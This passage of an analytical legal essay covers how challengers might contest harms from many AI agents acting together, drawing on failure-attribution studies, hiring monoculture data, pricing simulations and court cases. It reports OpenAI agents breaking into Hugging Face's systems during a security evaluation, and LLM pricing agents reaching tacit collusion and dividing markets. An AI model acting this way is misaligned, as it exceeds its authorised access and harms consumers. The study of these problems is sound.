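The high scores in the third row are for failures that were created deliberately. According to *ReCast* (2026), Who&When Pro was built by planting one error in each of a set of successful runs and keeping the runs that then failed. The cause of each failure is therefore known, although the official scoring accepts more than one answer in some cases. The LongRCA failures occurred naturally, and the best method on them is only modestly better than always naming the role most often at fault in that type of task, which would be right 40.3% of the time.

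A better language model doesn't seem to be the main thing needed to find the right step. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026) tested its method with four models, and all four found the right step in 53% to 55% of cases on the program-assembled part of Who&When. On the hand-built team, the method's best result was 29.3%. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) compared six methods using Claude Sonnet 5.5, and none found the right step for the hand-built team in more than 36.2% of cases.

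Tracing a failure is hard partly because experts disagree about the right answer. When two people independently labelled the same LongRCA failure, they named the same role in 66.1% of comparisons and the same step in only 40.3%. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts judged every step of 289 runs and differed over which step caused the failure in up to about 60% of cases. In one example, an analyst faults an agent for not searching the web first, while another thinks it was fine to start by writing code. The paper concludes that earlier tests made language models look worse than they are by accepting only one answer where several were reasonable. That may well be right, but such disagreement still makes a challenger's case harder, because the respondent can hire an expert who disagrees with hers.

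Some of the disagreement is about which standard to apply, so even a complete record would not settle it. Suppose one agent invents a fact, and two steps later a second agent, whose job is to check facts, lets it through. Under the definition that Zhang and colleagues use for Who&When, the first agent is at fault because its mistake came first. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, would pick the checker, because the run could still have succeeded until the checker failed. A challenger who holds a marketplace responsible for not catching a bad price is relying on the second view and should say so.

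The scores also need some discounting. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) warns that they depend on where the labelled step tends to sit in the log, so it measures success as the gain over guessing from position alone. All these experiments also start from a failed task, which is a bigger problem for a challenger. In an emergent outcome, every agent may have done its own job properly, leaving no mistaken step to find, but a method that must name one agent will still do so.

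One result from 2025 is more encouraging. Zhang and colleagues counted how often each agent in the hand-built team was at fault across all the failures. All three of their methods correctly identified the agent most often at fault, although they did poorly on single cases. Someone with many similar cases may therefore learn more by pooling them than by investigating one thoroughly.

### Records that stop at the company's edge

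In these experiments the investigator had a single log covering every agent, but a log of what the agents wrote is often not enough. Chen and colleagues estimate that in at least 21% of the Who&When failures, a developer could not reliably find the cause from the agents' outputs alone. They built a set of 220 failures with complete records, including the instructions and messages each agent received. One of their methods found the right agent in 66% of these failures and the right step in 30%. When they removed the inputs and the description of the system, the figures dropped to 54% and 17%. An outsider who gets any log will usually see only outputs, so she should also ask for what each agent received.

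Chen and colleagues also tried the most direct version of the third step, which is to go back to a suspicious point, change what the agent did, and run the system again. This raised the success rate for steps from 30.3% to 33.3% and hardly helped with agents. It also requires rerunning the system, which nobody can do with a market full of other people's agents.

Tracing an outcome gets harder when the agents belong to different companies, but it can be difficult even within one. Solozobov (2026), in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, distinguishes records that show a firm followed its process from records that let someone reconstruct and judge a decision. A company can have the first kind without the second. In his example, a fraud model gives a payment a risk score of 0.72, a separate rule sends only payments scoring above 0.75 to a human reviewer, and the payment goes through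 and turns out to be fraudulent. To learn whether the score or the threshold was at fault, an investigator has to join the model's log to the rule's log, and different subsystems may keep them in different formats and for different lengths of time.

The two halves can also be in different firms. For example, a shop's agent asks a supplier's agent for a recommended price, and the supplier's agent buys a demand forecast from a third company. The shop's log contains a price with no reasons, the supplier's log contains a forecast with no source data, and the forecaster doesn't know how anyone used its figure. Each firm can truthfully say that its own part was in order. Solozobov argues that with AI agents, the decision is spread across many agents and the evidence across many systems, and it becomes unclear who is responsible for which part. He bases this on analysis rather than an experiment,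 but it fits what Chen and colleagues found when they removed the inputs.

In Alqithami's simulations, every interaction goes into a shared ledger that nobody can secretly alter, and software estimates who influenced whom by testing whether one agent's past behaviour helps to predict another's. In tests where 10% of the agents were adversaries, the software's top suspect was the right one 97% of the time on average. But those tests had culprits to find, which a real case may not, and one agent's behaviour can help to predict another's without causing it. Two sellers that both react to the same heatwave can look as if one is following the other. Outside a simulation, competing firms also have little reason to keep such a ledger unless the system's design requires both the ledger and a way to identify whose agent is whose.

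### When to stop looking

In July 2026 hundreds of AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to August reports by OpenAI and by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, the agents were OpenAI's and had been working together during a security evaluation. An engineer who wants to prevent a repeat has good reason to find out which agent did what. Hugging Face would not need most of that detail to contest the outcome, because one company ran all the agents. That company had the records, could stop the agents, and could be held responsible for them whatever each had contributed. Hugging Face would have gained nothing by proving that one agent's degree of responsibility was 1/200 instead of 1/300.

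This suggests that tracing an outcome further is worthwhile only while the next finding could change who has to answer for it or what they would have to do. The applicant should continue until she knows whether her forty employers share a supplier, because that could replace forty respondents with one. If they do, she can stop without reconstructing how each employer handled her file. If they use forty separately built models that all learned the same habit from similar data, more logs will only show her the same habit in each model.

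With the thousand sellers, a challenger should check for a secret agreement, a common pricing program and a platform that could have stepped in, any of which would give her a respondent. If she has looked properly and found none, she should stop searching for a culprit, even though there will always be another log to ask for. Searching longer takes time, and someone who must find a culprit tends to settle on whoever kept the best records. She does better to prove the joint effect of all the sellers, and to reopen the search only if new evidence points to a single choice behind their prices.

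## Proving a joint effect without a culprit

A challenger who names no culprit still has to prove that there was a joint effect. If she complains that a thousand sellers' programs have together raised prices by 10%, she is claiming that prices would be lower if the programs did not react to one another. Anyone can look up the actual prices, but she has to estimate the lower ones because they never existed. Her estimate of what would have happened without the joint effect is called the baseline. Her evidence is the gap between the baseline and the actual outcome, so a respondent who can't dispute the actual prices will dispute the baseline.

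She can get a baseline in three ways. She can calculate what would have happened if everyone had decided independently. She can look for places or periods where the suspected cause was absent, which economists call a natural experiment. Or she can simulate the situation and change the suspected cause. The first method suits yes-or-no decisions, such as job rejections. It is of little use for prices, because competing sellers' prices move together whenever their costs do, even in a healthy market.

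### Five employers and one model

Suppose five employers each reject 60% of their applicants. If their decisions are independent, the share of people who get five rejections is

0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.078,

or 7.8%. Now suppose all five use one model with the same cut-off. The 60% who fail at one employer also fail at the other four, so 60% of applicants get no interview anywhere. Each employer still rejects 60%, so an auditor who visited them one at a time would see no change.

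Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, call this outcome homogenization. They measure it by dividing the observed rate of failure with every decider by the rate that independence predicts. For k employers with rejection rates f₁ to fₖ, the ratio is

H = (share of applicants whom all k reject) ÷ (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₖ).

A ratio of 1 matches independence. Here the shared model gives 0.6 ÷ 0.078, or about 7.7.

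The highest possible ratio depends on how many employers there are and how strict they are. If five employers each reject 90% of applicants, even a single shared model gives a ratio of only 1.5. If ten employers each reject 60%, it gives a ratio of 99. A challenger should therefore state both percentages next to the ratio, and shouldn't conclude from a higher ratio that one industry is worse than another.

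Different models can also share training data or a foundation model (a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to particular tasks). Bommasani and colleagues trained sets of models on loan and census records. The models in a set learned either from the same people's records or from those of different people in the same dataset. Sharing records generally raised the ratio, although error rates were nearly identical either way. Sharing a foundation model had mixed effects. On image tasks, the models that shared no foundation model had the highest ratio, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. So a challenger who learns that her employers' software all rests on the same foundation model has a reason to measure the ratio, but she can't assume it will be high.

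Commercial systems tend to fail on the same cases. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) compared three systems on each of eleven datasets, using systems from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon. On every dataset, all three failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent. In one test of speech recognition, the three had error rates of 21.7%, 25.9% and 47.2%. If their failures were independent, all three would fail on 2.7% of the recordings, the product of those rates. They all failed on 12.9%, which is 4.9 times the expected rate.

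Toups and colleagues followed the systems for three years and found that improvements went mostly to cases the rival systems already handled. On one dataset, Amazon's system began to handle correctly 78 cases that both rivals got wrong, but started failing on 78 others that both rivals also got wrong. This is evidence against an argument a respondent might make, that competition will fix the problem as the systems improve.

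One person's run of rejections proves much less than a ratio for a whole population. Suppose the forty employers that turned down our applicant each reject 95% of the people who apply. Then about 13% of applicants would be rejected by all forty even if the employers decided independently. If each employer rejects only 60%, independent decisions would lead to forty rejections for fewer than one in 700 million applicants. That rules out coincidence, but she may still be badly qualified.

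### When applicants differ

Suppose 40% of applicants lack a certificate that the job really does require. Each of the five employers, deciding alone, rejects 90% of these people and 40% of everyone else. Each still rejects 60% overall, but the share whom all five reject is now

0.4 × 0.9⁵ + 0.6 × 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.242.

The ratio is 3.1, and the employers share nothing except an accurate view of who has the certificate.

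| Five employers, each rejecting 60% | Share whom all five reject | Ratio to simple independence |
|---|---|---|
| Separate decisions, similar applicants | 7.8% | 1.0 |
| Separate decisions, 40% lack the certificate | 24.2% | 3.1 |
| One shared model | 60% | 7.7 |

To adjust for this, the challenger sorts applicants into groups with similar qualifications, calculates the independent rate within each group, and averages the rates, weighted by group size. Her baseline rises from 7.8% to 24.2%, and the shared model's ratio falls from 7.7 to 2.5. She could also look only at people who have the certificate. If employers decided independently, about 1% of these applicants would be rejected by all of them, so if 10% were in fact rejected everywhere, the ratio would be roughly ten. A respondent would find it hardest to attribute rejections to merit in this group.

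Toups and colleagues tried the same kind of adjustment by dividing their cases into easy and hard ones. This accounted for the failures only if about a quarter of the cases were about 3.5 times harder than average, an assumption they call quite extreme. They still prefer simple independence as a baseline, because what counts as hard depends on who is judging.

This matters for the applicant with forty rejections. If the employers' expert groups applicants by whether they have a career gap, the excess may disappear, because everyone with a gap is rejected everywhere and the baseline for that group is already 100%. But her complaint is that the gap, a year she spent nursing a parent, has nothing to do with the work. She should accept adjustments for what the job requires and contest any others.

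Even a careful adjustment misses qualifications that nobody recorded. An experiment can avoid this by holding qualifications fixed, as Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) did in *Monocultural Biases*. They had ten language models choose between two invented job applicants, then changed only the name and graduation year of one applicant to signal a different race, gender or age. They tested each model before and after post-training, the later training stage in which a model learns to follow instructions and give useful answers.

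Bone and colleagues counted an applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten models picked her less than half the time. If each model's result were a coin toss, this rule would exclude about 1% of applicants. The models excluded 5.6% before post-training and 17.3% after it. Most of the extra agreement was unrelated to the altered names and dates, and Bone and colleagues think it probably reflects better assessment of qualifications. But after post-training the models excluded 20.1% of the older applicants and 14.5% of the younger ones, although the two groups had the same qualifications. That gap could be more useful to a challenger than the much larger 17.3% overall rate, because a respondent can defend most of those exclusions. However, the experiment used brief profiles instead of full CVs, so it shows how these models respond to a given prompt, not what any employer did.

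When a decision has a right answer, she can also count only the mistakes, because agreement about merit doesn't explain why models are wrong about the same people. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that language models make strongly correlated errors, and warns that this could lead to some applicants being rejected everywhere they apply.

### Four million applications

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studies real hiring through the records of pymetrics, a company that screens applicants by having them play online games. The records cover 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Pymetrics screened for 1,746 positions with 555 models, 42 of which served more than one employer. Even where the models differed, twelve of the games were the same for every position, and pymetrics reused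 an applicant's results for 330 days.

Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% were recommended for none of them. The models rejected 41.8% of applications on average. If every position had rejected applicants at that rate, independently of the others, about 3% would have been rejected by all four. Bommasani and colleagues used each position's own rejection rate instead, and found that more people were rejected everywhere than independence would predict, whatever the number of applications.

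To check that independence is a fair baseline, Bommasani and colleagues used an earlier experiment in which Patrick Kline and colleagues sent some 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American firms. Those firms probably screened applicants in different ways, and the share of applicants passed over by all of them was close to what independence predicts. Bommasani and colleagues infer that the excess in the pymetrics records may be specific to centralised screening.

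This comparison is weaker than it looks because the invented applications were meant to be equally appealing, so the firms had few differences in merit to agree about. Real applicants differ in merit, which probably explains some of the pymetrics excess. The records show that the same people failed repeatedly, but not how much of this would disappear if the employers had used different vendors.

Since the models always give the same answer to the same input, pymetrics could also score people for jobs they had never applied for. It ran 939 applicants through 495 models, and the least successful applicant was recommended by 52 of them. But people don't apply for every job, so Bommasani and colleagues also tried a more realistic range of jobs for each person. An applicant then needed 25 applications to bring the risk of failing everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models' decisions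 had been independent. A tribunal may find those 15 extra applications easier to weigh than a ratio.

A high ratio also doesn't show that software is to blame. Toups and colleagues compared two dermatologists with two diagnostic models on 656 images of skin lesions, and the dermatologists' results were more homogeneous than the models'. A high ratio doesn't show that applicants as a whole are worse off, either. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a theoretical model in which shared screening can leave firms worse off but raise the average applicant's welfare. A higher average doesn't help someone whom every firm rejects, but she has to argue from her own exclusion and can't assume that everyone would be better off with separate models.

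### Petrol stations before and after

Suppose that in towns where both petrol stations adopt pricing software, their margin over the wholesale cost rises from 8 cents a litre to 10. In similar towns where neither adopts it, the margin rises from 8 to 8.5. Half a cent of the rise would apparently have happened without the software, so the estimated joint effect is 1.5 cents. These figures are made up, but something close to this experiment happened in Germany when such software became widely available to petrol stations in 2017.

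Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu studied the German retail petrol market in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024). They had no list of the stations that had bought pricing software, so they inferred adoption from abrupt changes in how often a station altered its price, by how much, and how quickly it responded to a rival. Because a station might adopt software when its business was already changing, they used adoption across its brand to predict whether the station would adopt.

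Margins rose only at stations that had competitors. In markets with two or three stations, they rose only where every station had adopted.

This pattern is close to ideal for a challenger. If the software had only helped stations predict demand, those with no rivals should have gained too. And because margins didn't rise when only some of the stations adopted it, the effect comes from their combined use of the software. But a challenger can't tell from the prices which program a station was running or what its owner had set it to do. The finding is also an average over many markets, so a motorist in one town would still have to show that the two stations there fit the pattern.

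Comparing firms that use AI pricing with firms that don't is less convincing, since a firm that plans to raise its prices may have more reason to buy the software. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024, updated August 2026) cites a recent study in which markups grew faster at firms that had adopted AI pricing. That finding alone doesn't show whether the faster growth was a joint effect or the result of each firm's own plans.

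### Two sellers in a laboratory

In a simulation, the researcher knows the competitive price exactly, because she wrote the market. Fish and colleagues use a market that Calvano and colleagues designed for a 2020 experiment. Two sellers make similar products at a cost of 1 per unit. If they charge p₁ and p₂, the first one sells

q₁ = 100 × e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) ÷ [e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1]

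units, where the final 1 stands for customers who buy from neither. The competitive price is the one at which neither seller could earn more in a single round by changing its own price. Here it is about 1.47, and each seller earns 22.3 a round. A monopolist that owned both would charge about 1.92 and earn 33.7 from each.

The higher price is hard to sustain because if one seller stays at 1.92, the other can drop to 1.66 and earn 41.2 that round. The second seller has a reason to hold its price only if it expects the first to retaliate. If the first would drop to the competitive price in the next round, undercutting earns about 63 over the two rounds, while staying at 1.92 earns about 67. Sellers that reason this way can keep prices high without agreeing to, which is called tacit collusion and may or may not be illegal.

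Calvano and colleagues had programs set prices using Q-learning, a method in which a program tries out actions, records the reward from each, and increasingly repeats the best. As Fish and colleagues describe the result, the programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level and to punish price cuts with low prices that gradually faded over several rounds, though nobody had told them to do either.

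Some doubted that this would happen outside the laboratory, because such programs need long and expensive training and competitors can easily exploit them. *Institutional AI* (2026) notes that the result's stability varies with the timing of moves and with what the sellers can observe. Fish and colleagues cite another experiment in which telling the programs that lower prices bring more sales substantially changed the result.

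Fish and colleagues put two language models, which need no special training to set prices, in the same market. Each agent received its own sales and both sellers' past prices, along with instructions to maximise long-run profit. Neither could send messages or was told that its competitor was a program. In runs of 300 rounds with GPT-4, prices settled above the competitive level.

How high the agents set their prices depended on a few words in their instructions. One version repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability. The other included the statement that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". Over 21 runs of each, the first version led to clearly higher prices and to profits close to a monopolist's. Agents given the first version said when asked that lower prices sell more, so they already knew this, and the wording seems to have changed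 what they paid attention to.

The researchers also tested why the agents kept prices up. They went back to early rounds of finished runs, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and reran the market from there. The agent then set substantially higher prices, which is good evidence that trying to avoid a price war was one reason the agents kept prices up.

It is less clear how well the finding applies to real markets. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) points out that most such experiments use identical or nearly identical agents in very simple markets, and it tests agents with different levels of patience. Patience could matter because, in the arithmetic above, an agent that cares only about the current round will take the 41.2. Fish and colleagues report that their result survives random noise, unequal demand, different kinds of pricing agents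 and a much newer model, GPT-5.2. But with a thousand sellers instead of two, hardly anyone would notice one seller's price cut, let alone punish it.

A simulation can prove that ordinary instructions are enough to produce high prices, which defeats the reply that only an agreement could produce them. Since it can't prove that this happened in a particular market, the challenger would also want the instructions the sellers actually used, because a simulation with the wrong wording may put the price too high or too low. She would want to see the same behaviour in the real prices too, such as cuts that rivals answer with their own before prices gradually rise again over several rounds. There may also be evidence beyond prices. *Institutional AI* describes an experiment in which language-model firms divided the products between them without communicating.

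### Groups that behave unlike their members

A respondent may offer a different kind of baseline by testing every agent separately and finding each harmless. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli tested whether this is enough in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2025). They repeatedly paired up language-model agents and rewarded each pair if both agents chose the same name for something. The populations settled on shared conventions with no one in charge. Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues, in *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems* (2025), summarise the result as showing that a population could come to favour one choice even though its members had shown no such preference individually.

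Agents might pick A and B equally often at first, but give up B slightly more readily after a failed match. A test of each agent's first choice would find no bias, but after many rounds nearly all of them would be choosing A.

Madigan and colleagues looked for the same thing in financial decisions. They had groups of three language models discuss a person's record until they agreed on whether the person earned more than $50,000 a year or, in other cases, whether the person was a bad credit risk. Their simplest measure of bias was the difference between the models' accuracy for men and for women. In one group, the three models had gaps of 10.8 to 11.5 percentage points when working alone. After discussion, the group's gap was 13.3 or 13.6, depending on the format. In another group, the models had gaps of 9.5 to 10.9 alone, and discussion reduced the gap to 9.2 or 7.7.

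Across all the groups, the median gap shrank by 3% on the income records and by 8% on the credit records, but in the worst 1% of comparisons the gap more than doubled. The individual examples need some caution because the income test used only 488 people. If half of them were women, two percentage points of accuracy among the women would be about five people. Percentage changes can also look dramatic when a model's own gap was tiny.

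Even so, a respondent can't answer a complaint about what the agents do together with a clean test of each one. Nor can the challenger assume that the group is more biased than its members, because discussion reduced the bias more often than it increased it. She needs a test of the actual group, with the same models and the same rules for discussion, and usually only the company that runs the group can do that.

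## Finding a decision that existing law will review

A challenger who can prove a joint effect must still identify something for a court to review. Courts mostly hear complaints about specific acts, such as refusing a loan or signing a cartel agreement. In two areas of law, American judges have rejected complaints about patterns, and their reasons show what a challenger has to find instead.

### A programme is not an action

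The US Bureau of Land Management decides, tract by tract, whether federal land should be open to uses such as mining. The National Wildlife Federation, a conservation group, sued over how the Bureau was running its whole "land withdrawal review program". In *Lujan v. National Wildlife Federation* (1990), a US Supreme Court majority held that the programme was only a name for about 1,250 separate decisions, with more to come. The group could challenge a particular decision that harmed one of its members, but had to take complaints about the programme to the Bureau or Congress. Two members had sworn that they used land "in the vicinity" of affected tracts, but the majority found this too vague to show that any one decision had affected them.

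The Administrative Procedure Act, the general U.S. statute for challenging federal agencies, lets people challenge an "agency action", which includes a failure to act. Someone contesting an outcome nobody decided could therefore argue that an agency let it happen, but the Supreme Court's *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004) closed off most of this route. Congress had told the Bureau of Land Management to manage certain land in Utah so as not to impair its suitability as wilderness. Off-road vehicles were damaging the land, and an environmental group sued the Bureau under the Act for failing to stop them. The Court ruled unanimously that courts can compel only a discrete action that the law requires. The Bureau had to preserve the wilderness, but it was free to choose how. The group also pointed to the Bureau's land use plans, which the Court treated as statements of priorities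 that nobody could enforce.

This is a problem for Bart, the fisherman whose river two plants are poisoning. Suppose the authority responsible for keeping the poison below a legal cap were a federal agency, and he had no other statute to sue under. He could prove that the river was over the cap and still lose, because "keep the poison below the cap" describes a result rather than a specific act. He would do better if the law required the authority to issue new discharge limits within sixty days of a high reading. The Court gives a similar example. When Congress gave the telecommunications regulator six months to issue certain rules, a judge could have ordered it to issue them, but not told it what to put in them. Bart could likewise force the authority to decide on new limits, and he could then contest that decision.

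The justices reasonably wanted to keep judges from running agencies. But their rule gives more protection to an agency that does damage through many small permissions than to one that does the same damage with a single order.

### Parallel conduct is not an agreement

American cartel law has a similar gap. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans a "contract, combination ... or conspiracy" in restraint of trade, so it requires an agreement between at least two parties. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Bell Atlantic Corporation v. Twombly* (2007), telephone and internet customers inferred a conspiracy because the big regional phone companies had all stayed out of one another's territories and obstructed new competitors. The Court threw out the complaint because each company could have acted this way purely in its own interest. It added that even "conscious parallelism", in which a few large firms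 recognise their interdependence and price accordingly, is "not in itself unlawful".

Lawyers call an agreement "tacit" when the parties reached an understanding without putting it into words, but economists use "tacit collusion" for conduct that involves no understanding at all. A claimant who proves only the economists' kind has more or less proved the respondents' defence that they had no agreement. The laboratory evidence that pricing agents can reach high prices by themselves is therefore a problem for the claimant, because the better it explains the prices, the less reason a judge has to infer an agreement.

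Under *Twombly*, her complaint must also contain enough facts to suggest an agreement before the court will allow discovery, when each side must hand over documents. The Court was concerned about the cost of discovery. The proposed class covered at least 90% of the country's local phone and fast-internet subscribers, and companies may settle even a weak case to avoid the expense of searching seven years of records. But a pricing program's settings are in the seller's files, so an outsider may have only prices to plead. A sales brochure promising landlords that their rivals will follow the same recommendations could help her more than another year of price data.

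### Treating the score as the decision

A challenger who cannot contest the pattern can look for one earlier act on which all the later decisions depend. The EU's Court of Justice accepted an argument of this kind in December 2023, in case C-634/21 (*SCHUFA*). A lender had refused a loan to a German woman after SCHUFA, a credit-scoring company, gave her a poor score. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained its method in outline but kept the weights secret, and argued that the lender had made the decision.

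Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. A firm may make such decisions if a contract requires them, a specific law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. Where the firm relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand that a human step in, and she can give her own view and contest the decision. In a case about a credit score produced by the German agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself such a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise neither company could have helped the loan applicant much, because the lender had made the decision but only SCHUFA could explain the score.

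This could let an applicant in Europe with forty rejections contest one supplier's score, including the penalty for the year she spent nursing a parent, instead of writing to forty employers. She can also find out more than the German woman did. In February 2025, in a case about the scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the same Court held that a person is entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied to her data. A company that claims trade secrecy must let a court or regulator weigh its interest in secrecy against her interest in an explanation.

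The argument depends on how much each employer relied on the score. If all forty gave it modest weight alongside a CV and an interview, perhaps none of them drew strongly on it, even though its combined effect was enough to keep her out everywhere. The argument fails if the employers used forty separate models that had learned the same pattern. An accurate score can also be the reason every employer rejects her, in which case she has a decision to contest but may have no error to point to.

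In November 2025, the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 so that a firm could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made the same decision. This would make it harder to argue that the firm should not have automated the decision. The proposal would keep the right to contest and would not reverse *SCHUFA*. It needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states.

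### Treating the whole process as one practice

Under Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act, an employer can be liable for disparate impact, meaning a practice that looks neutral but falls more heavily on people of one race, sex, religion or national origin. The employer can defend the practice as related to the job and necessary for the business. An applicant who sues must normally identify which practice caused the difference. But if she shows that the elements of the employer's decision-making process "are not capable of separation for analysis", the court may treat the whole process as one practice (42 U.S.C. 2000e-2(k)(1)(B)(i)).

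Suppose an employer uses three AI agents in turn, to read CVs, score video interviews and rank the candidates. At each step women get through at 92% of the men's rate. Over the three steps that becomes

0.92 × 0.92 × 0.92 ≈ 0.78,

or 78%. By a long-standing rule of thumb, a ratio below 80% is a warning sign, so each step looks tolerable and the whole process does not. If the employer kept the pass rates for each step, the applicant has to challenge the steps separately. If the agents read one another's notes and revised their scores together, she can argue that nobody could separate their contributions and challenge the final ranking. The more tangled the system, the better this argument works, which is unusual among the routes open to her. It also gives employers a reason to keep proper records.

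The rule covers the process of "a respondent", so it can combine three agents at one employer but not agents at forty employers. The applicant also needs a protected characteristic. Nursing a parent isn't one, though she could try to show that women take breaks to nurse a parent more often than men, so the penalty for those breaks falls more heavily on women.

She can expect little help from the federal government. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement the lowest priority, and that September the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which investigates job discrimination, told its staff to close pending charges that rested on disparate impact alone. Applicants can still sue, because neither step repealed the statute. But they have to pay for the investigation themselves, and these claims depend on statistics that the employer holds.

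### Suing the common vendor

When many firms use one company's tool, a challenger can try to bring the case against that company. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty, applied for more than a hundred jobs with employers that used Workday's hiring software, and all of them rejected him. One rejection came in the middle of the night, less than an hour after he applied. Workday replied that its customers do the hiring. In July 2024 a federal judge in California allowed *Mobley v. Workday* to proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent, in the legal sense of someone who acts for another, because the employers had given it part of the job of rejecting applicants.

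In May 2025 the judge let Mobley pursue his age claim together with other applicants aged forty and over nationwide. Workday had objected that they had applied for different jobs with different employers, but the judge found that they shared the central question of whether Workday's recommendation system had a disparate impact on older applicants. Her order did not decide whether the software discriminates. Still, the case goes further towards challenging outcome homogenization than a series of suits against single employers could, because applicants to many employers can all bring their claims against Workday.

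Vendors of pricing software are harder to hold liable. In the Ninth Circuit's *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (2025), hotel guests sued several operators on the Las Vegas Strip that had licensed the same price-recommendation software. On appeal, the guests dropped their claim that the hotels had agreed among themselves to follow its recommendations. They still argued that the hotels' separate licensing contracts with Cendyn, the vendor, had "in the aggregate" pushed up room prices. Few American cases have come closer to challenging an emergent outcome directly.

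The Ninth Circuit examined the licences, which obliged each hotel to pay and Cendyn to supply the software but did not require any hotel to charge the recommended price. The hotels had signed up one by one between 2004 and about 2014, and the guests did not allege that Cendyn used one hotel's confidential data to advise another. The guests pointed to Cendyn's marketing, which put the acceptance rate for recommendations at 90%. The court still found that none of the contracts restrained competition for hotel rooms, so there were no restraints whose effects it could combine.

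The Justice Department had argued for liability even without a direct agreement among competitors, according to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Implications of Algorithmic Pricing* (2025). The American Antitrust Institute asked the Ninth Circuit to rehear the case before a larger panel (*AAI Asks En Banc Ninth Circuit to Reconsider Panel's Algorithmic Collusion Opinion*, 2025). The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in April 2026 (Arcieri, *High Court Turns Away Price-Fixing Case Against Vegas Hotels*, 2026).

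The judges had a point, because if a popular supplier and a later price rise were enough for a case, hotels could end up in court for all buying the same accounting software. But they tested the contracts one at a time, and contracts can together have an effect that none has alone. Evidence like that from the German petrol stations would be much better than a before-and-after comparison of prices, but under this ruling a claim based on it would still have needed an agreement that restrained competition.

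### What the RealPage cases won

Tenants did better against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. They alleged that landlords had conspired to inflate rents and exchanged sensitive pricing and leasing information. In July 2026 their lawyers, Scott+Scott, Robins Kaplan and Hausfeld (2026), announced settlements of $359,925,000 for people who had rented in properties licensed for the software between October 2018 and November 2025. The court approved them in October, as Strupp (2026) reported in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*. The defendants denied wrongdoing and the court never decided who was right, so later tenants can't cite the case as proof that such software is illegal.

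In May 2026, a federal judge in North Carolina signed the judgment that ended the Justice Department's own case (Dixon 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). RealPage admitted nothing but must stop using confidential data from other landlords to help set rents (WSOC-TV, *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*). North Carolina was still pursuing its separate claims at that point. Other local governments have also pursued the landlords. The District of Columbia has since settled with two more of them for $9.3 million (Law360, *DC Inks $9.3M Deals With 2 More Landlords In RealPage Case*).

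These cases suggest that a challenger should first look for pooled confidential data. Such data is evidence that information passed between competitors, even if only through the vendor, and claims tend to fail without it. Skadden's *Algorithmic Pricing Decisions Have Favored Defendants* describes a California case in which Yardi, another seller of rent software, won without a trial because its program did not mix its customers' non-public data. Skadden also mentions a similar case against Atlantic City hotels, then on appeal in the Third Circuit, whose judges do not have to follow the Ninth Circuit.

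Two states have changed the rules by statute. California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, covers any pricing method that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data, public or not. It bans using or distributing such a tool as part of a conspiracy, and coercing someone else to adopt its recommended price. The change to pleading rules may matter more. A complaint under California's own cartel law now needs facts that make an agreement plausible, but not facts that tend to rule out independent action. This helps people who suspect a hidden agreement, but the statute does not make prices unlawful if the sellers acted independently and coerced nobody.

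New York went further for housing. Since December 2025, landlords there may not knowingly or recklessly set rents by following software that collects and processes data from several landlords to recommend rents or other lease terms. A tenant does not have to prove that her landlord dealt with other landlords, because relying on the software is itself illegal. The law covers only homes, so a similar law would not help the Las Vegas guests. RealPage sued in November 2025 to have the law struck down on free-speech grounds, so a tenant should check the status of that case before relying on the law.

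### Damages when several companies' agents combine

All these routes start from a tool or process that somebody chose in advance. But AI agents can also put a system together while they work. Suppose a clinic's agent, made by one company, asks a second company's agent for a child's dose, and the second agent gets the figure from a third company's tool. The tool returns 5, meaning 5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, but the second agent passes on only the number, and the clinic's agent records a dose of 5 milligrams. The child weighs 20 kilograms and should have had 100 milligrams. Each company can argue that its product did what its manual said, and no person chose to combine the three.

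Srinivasan (2026) goes through the legal doctrines a claimant might try and finds that each one assumes something such a system lacks.

- Under the component-parts rule, someone who supplies a sound part generally isn't liable for a product that another firm builds badly with it. A court would have to decide whether the maker of the clinic's agent assembled this "product", although it never picked the parts.
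- An employer answers for what its employees do in the course of their work. By analogy a company might answer for its agent, but this depends on somebody having authorised what the agent did, and the clinic may not even know that the third company's tool exists.
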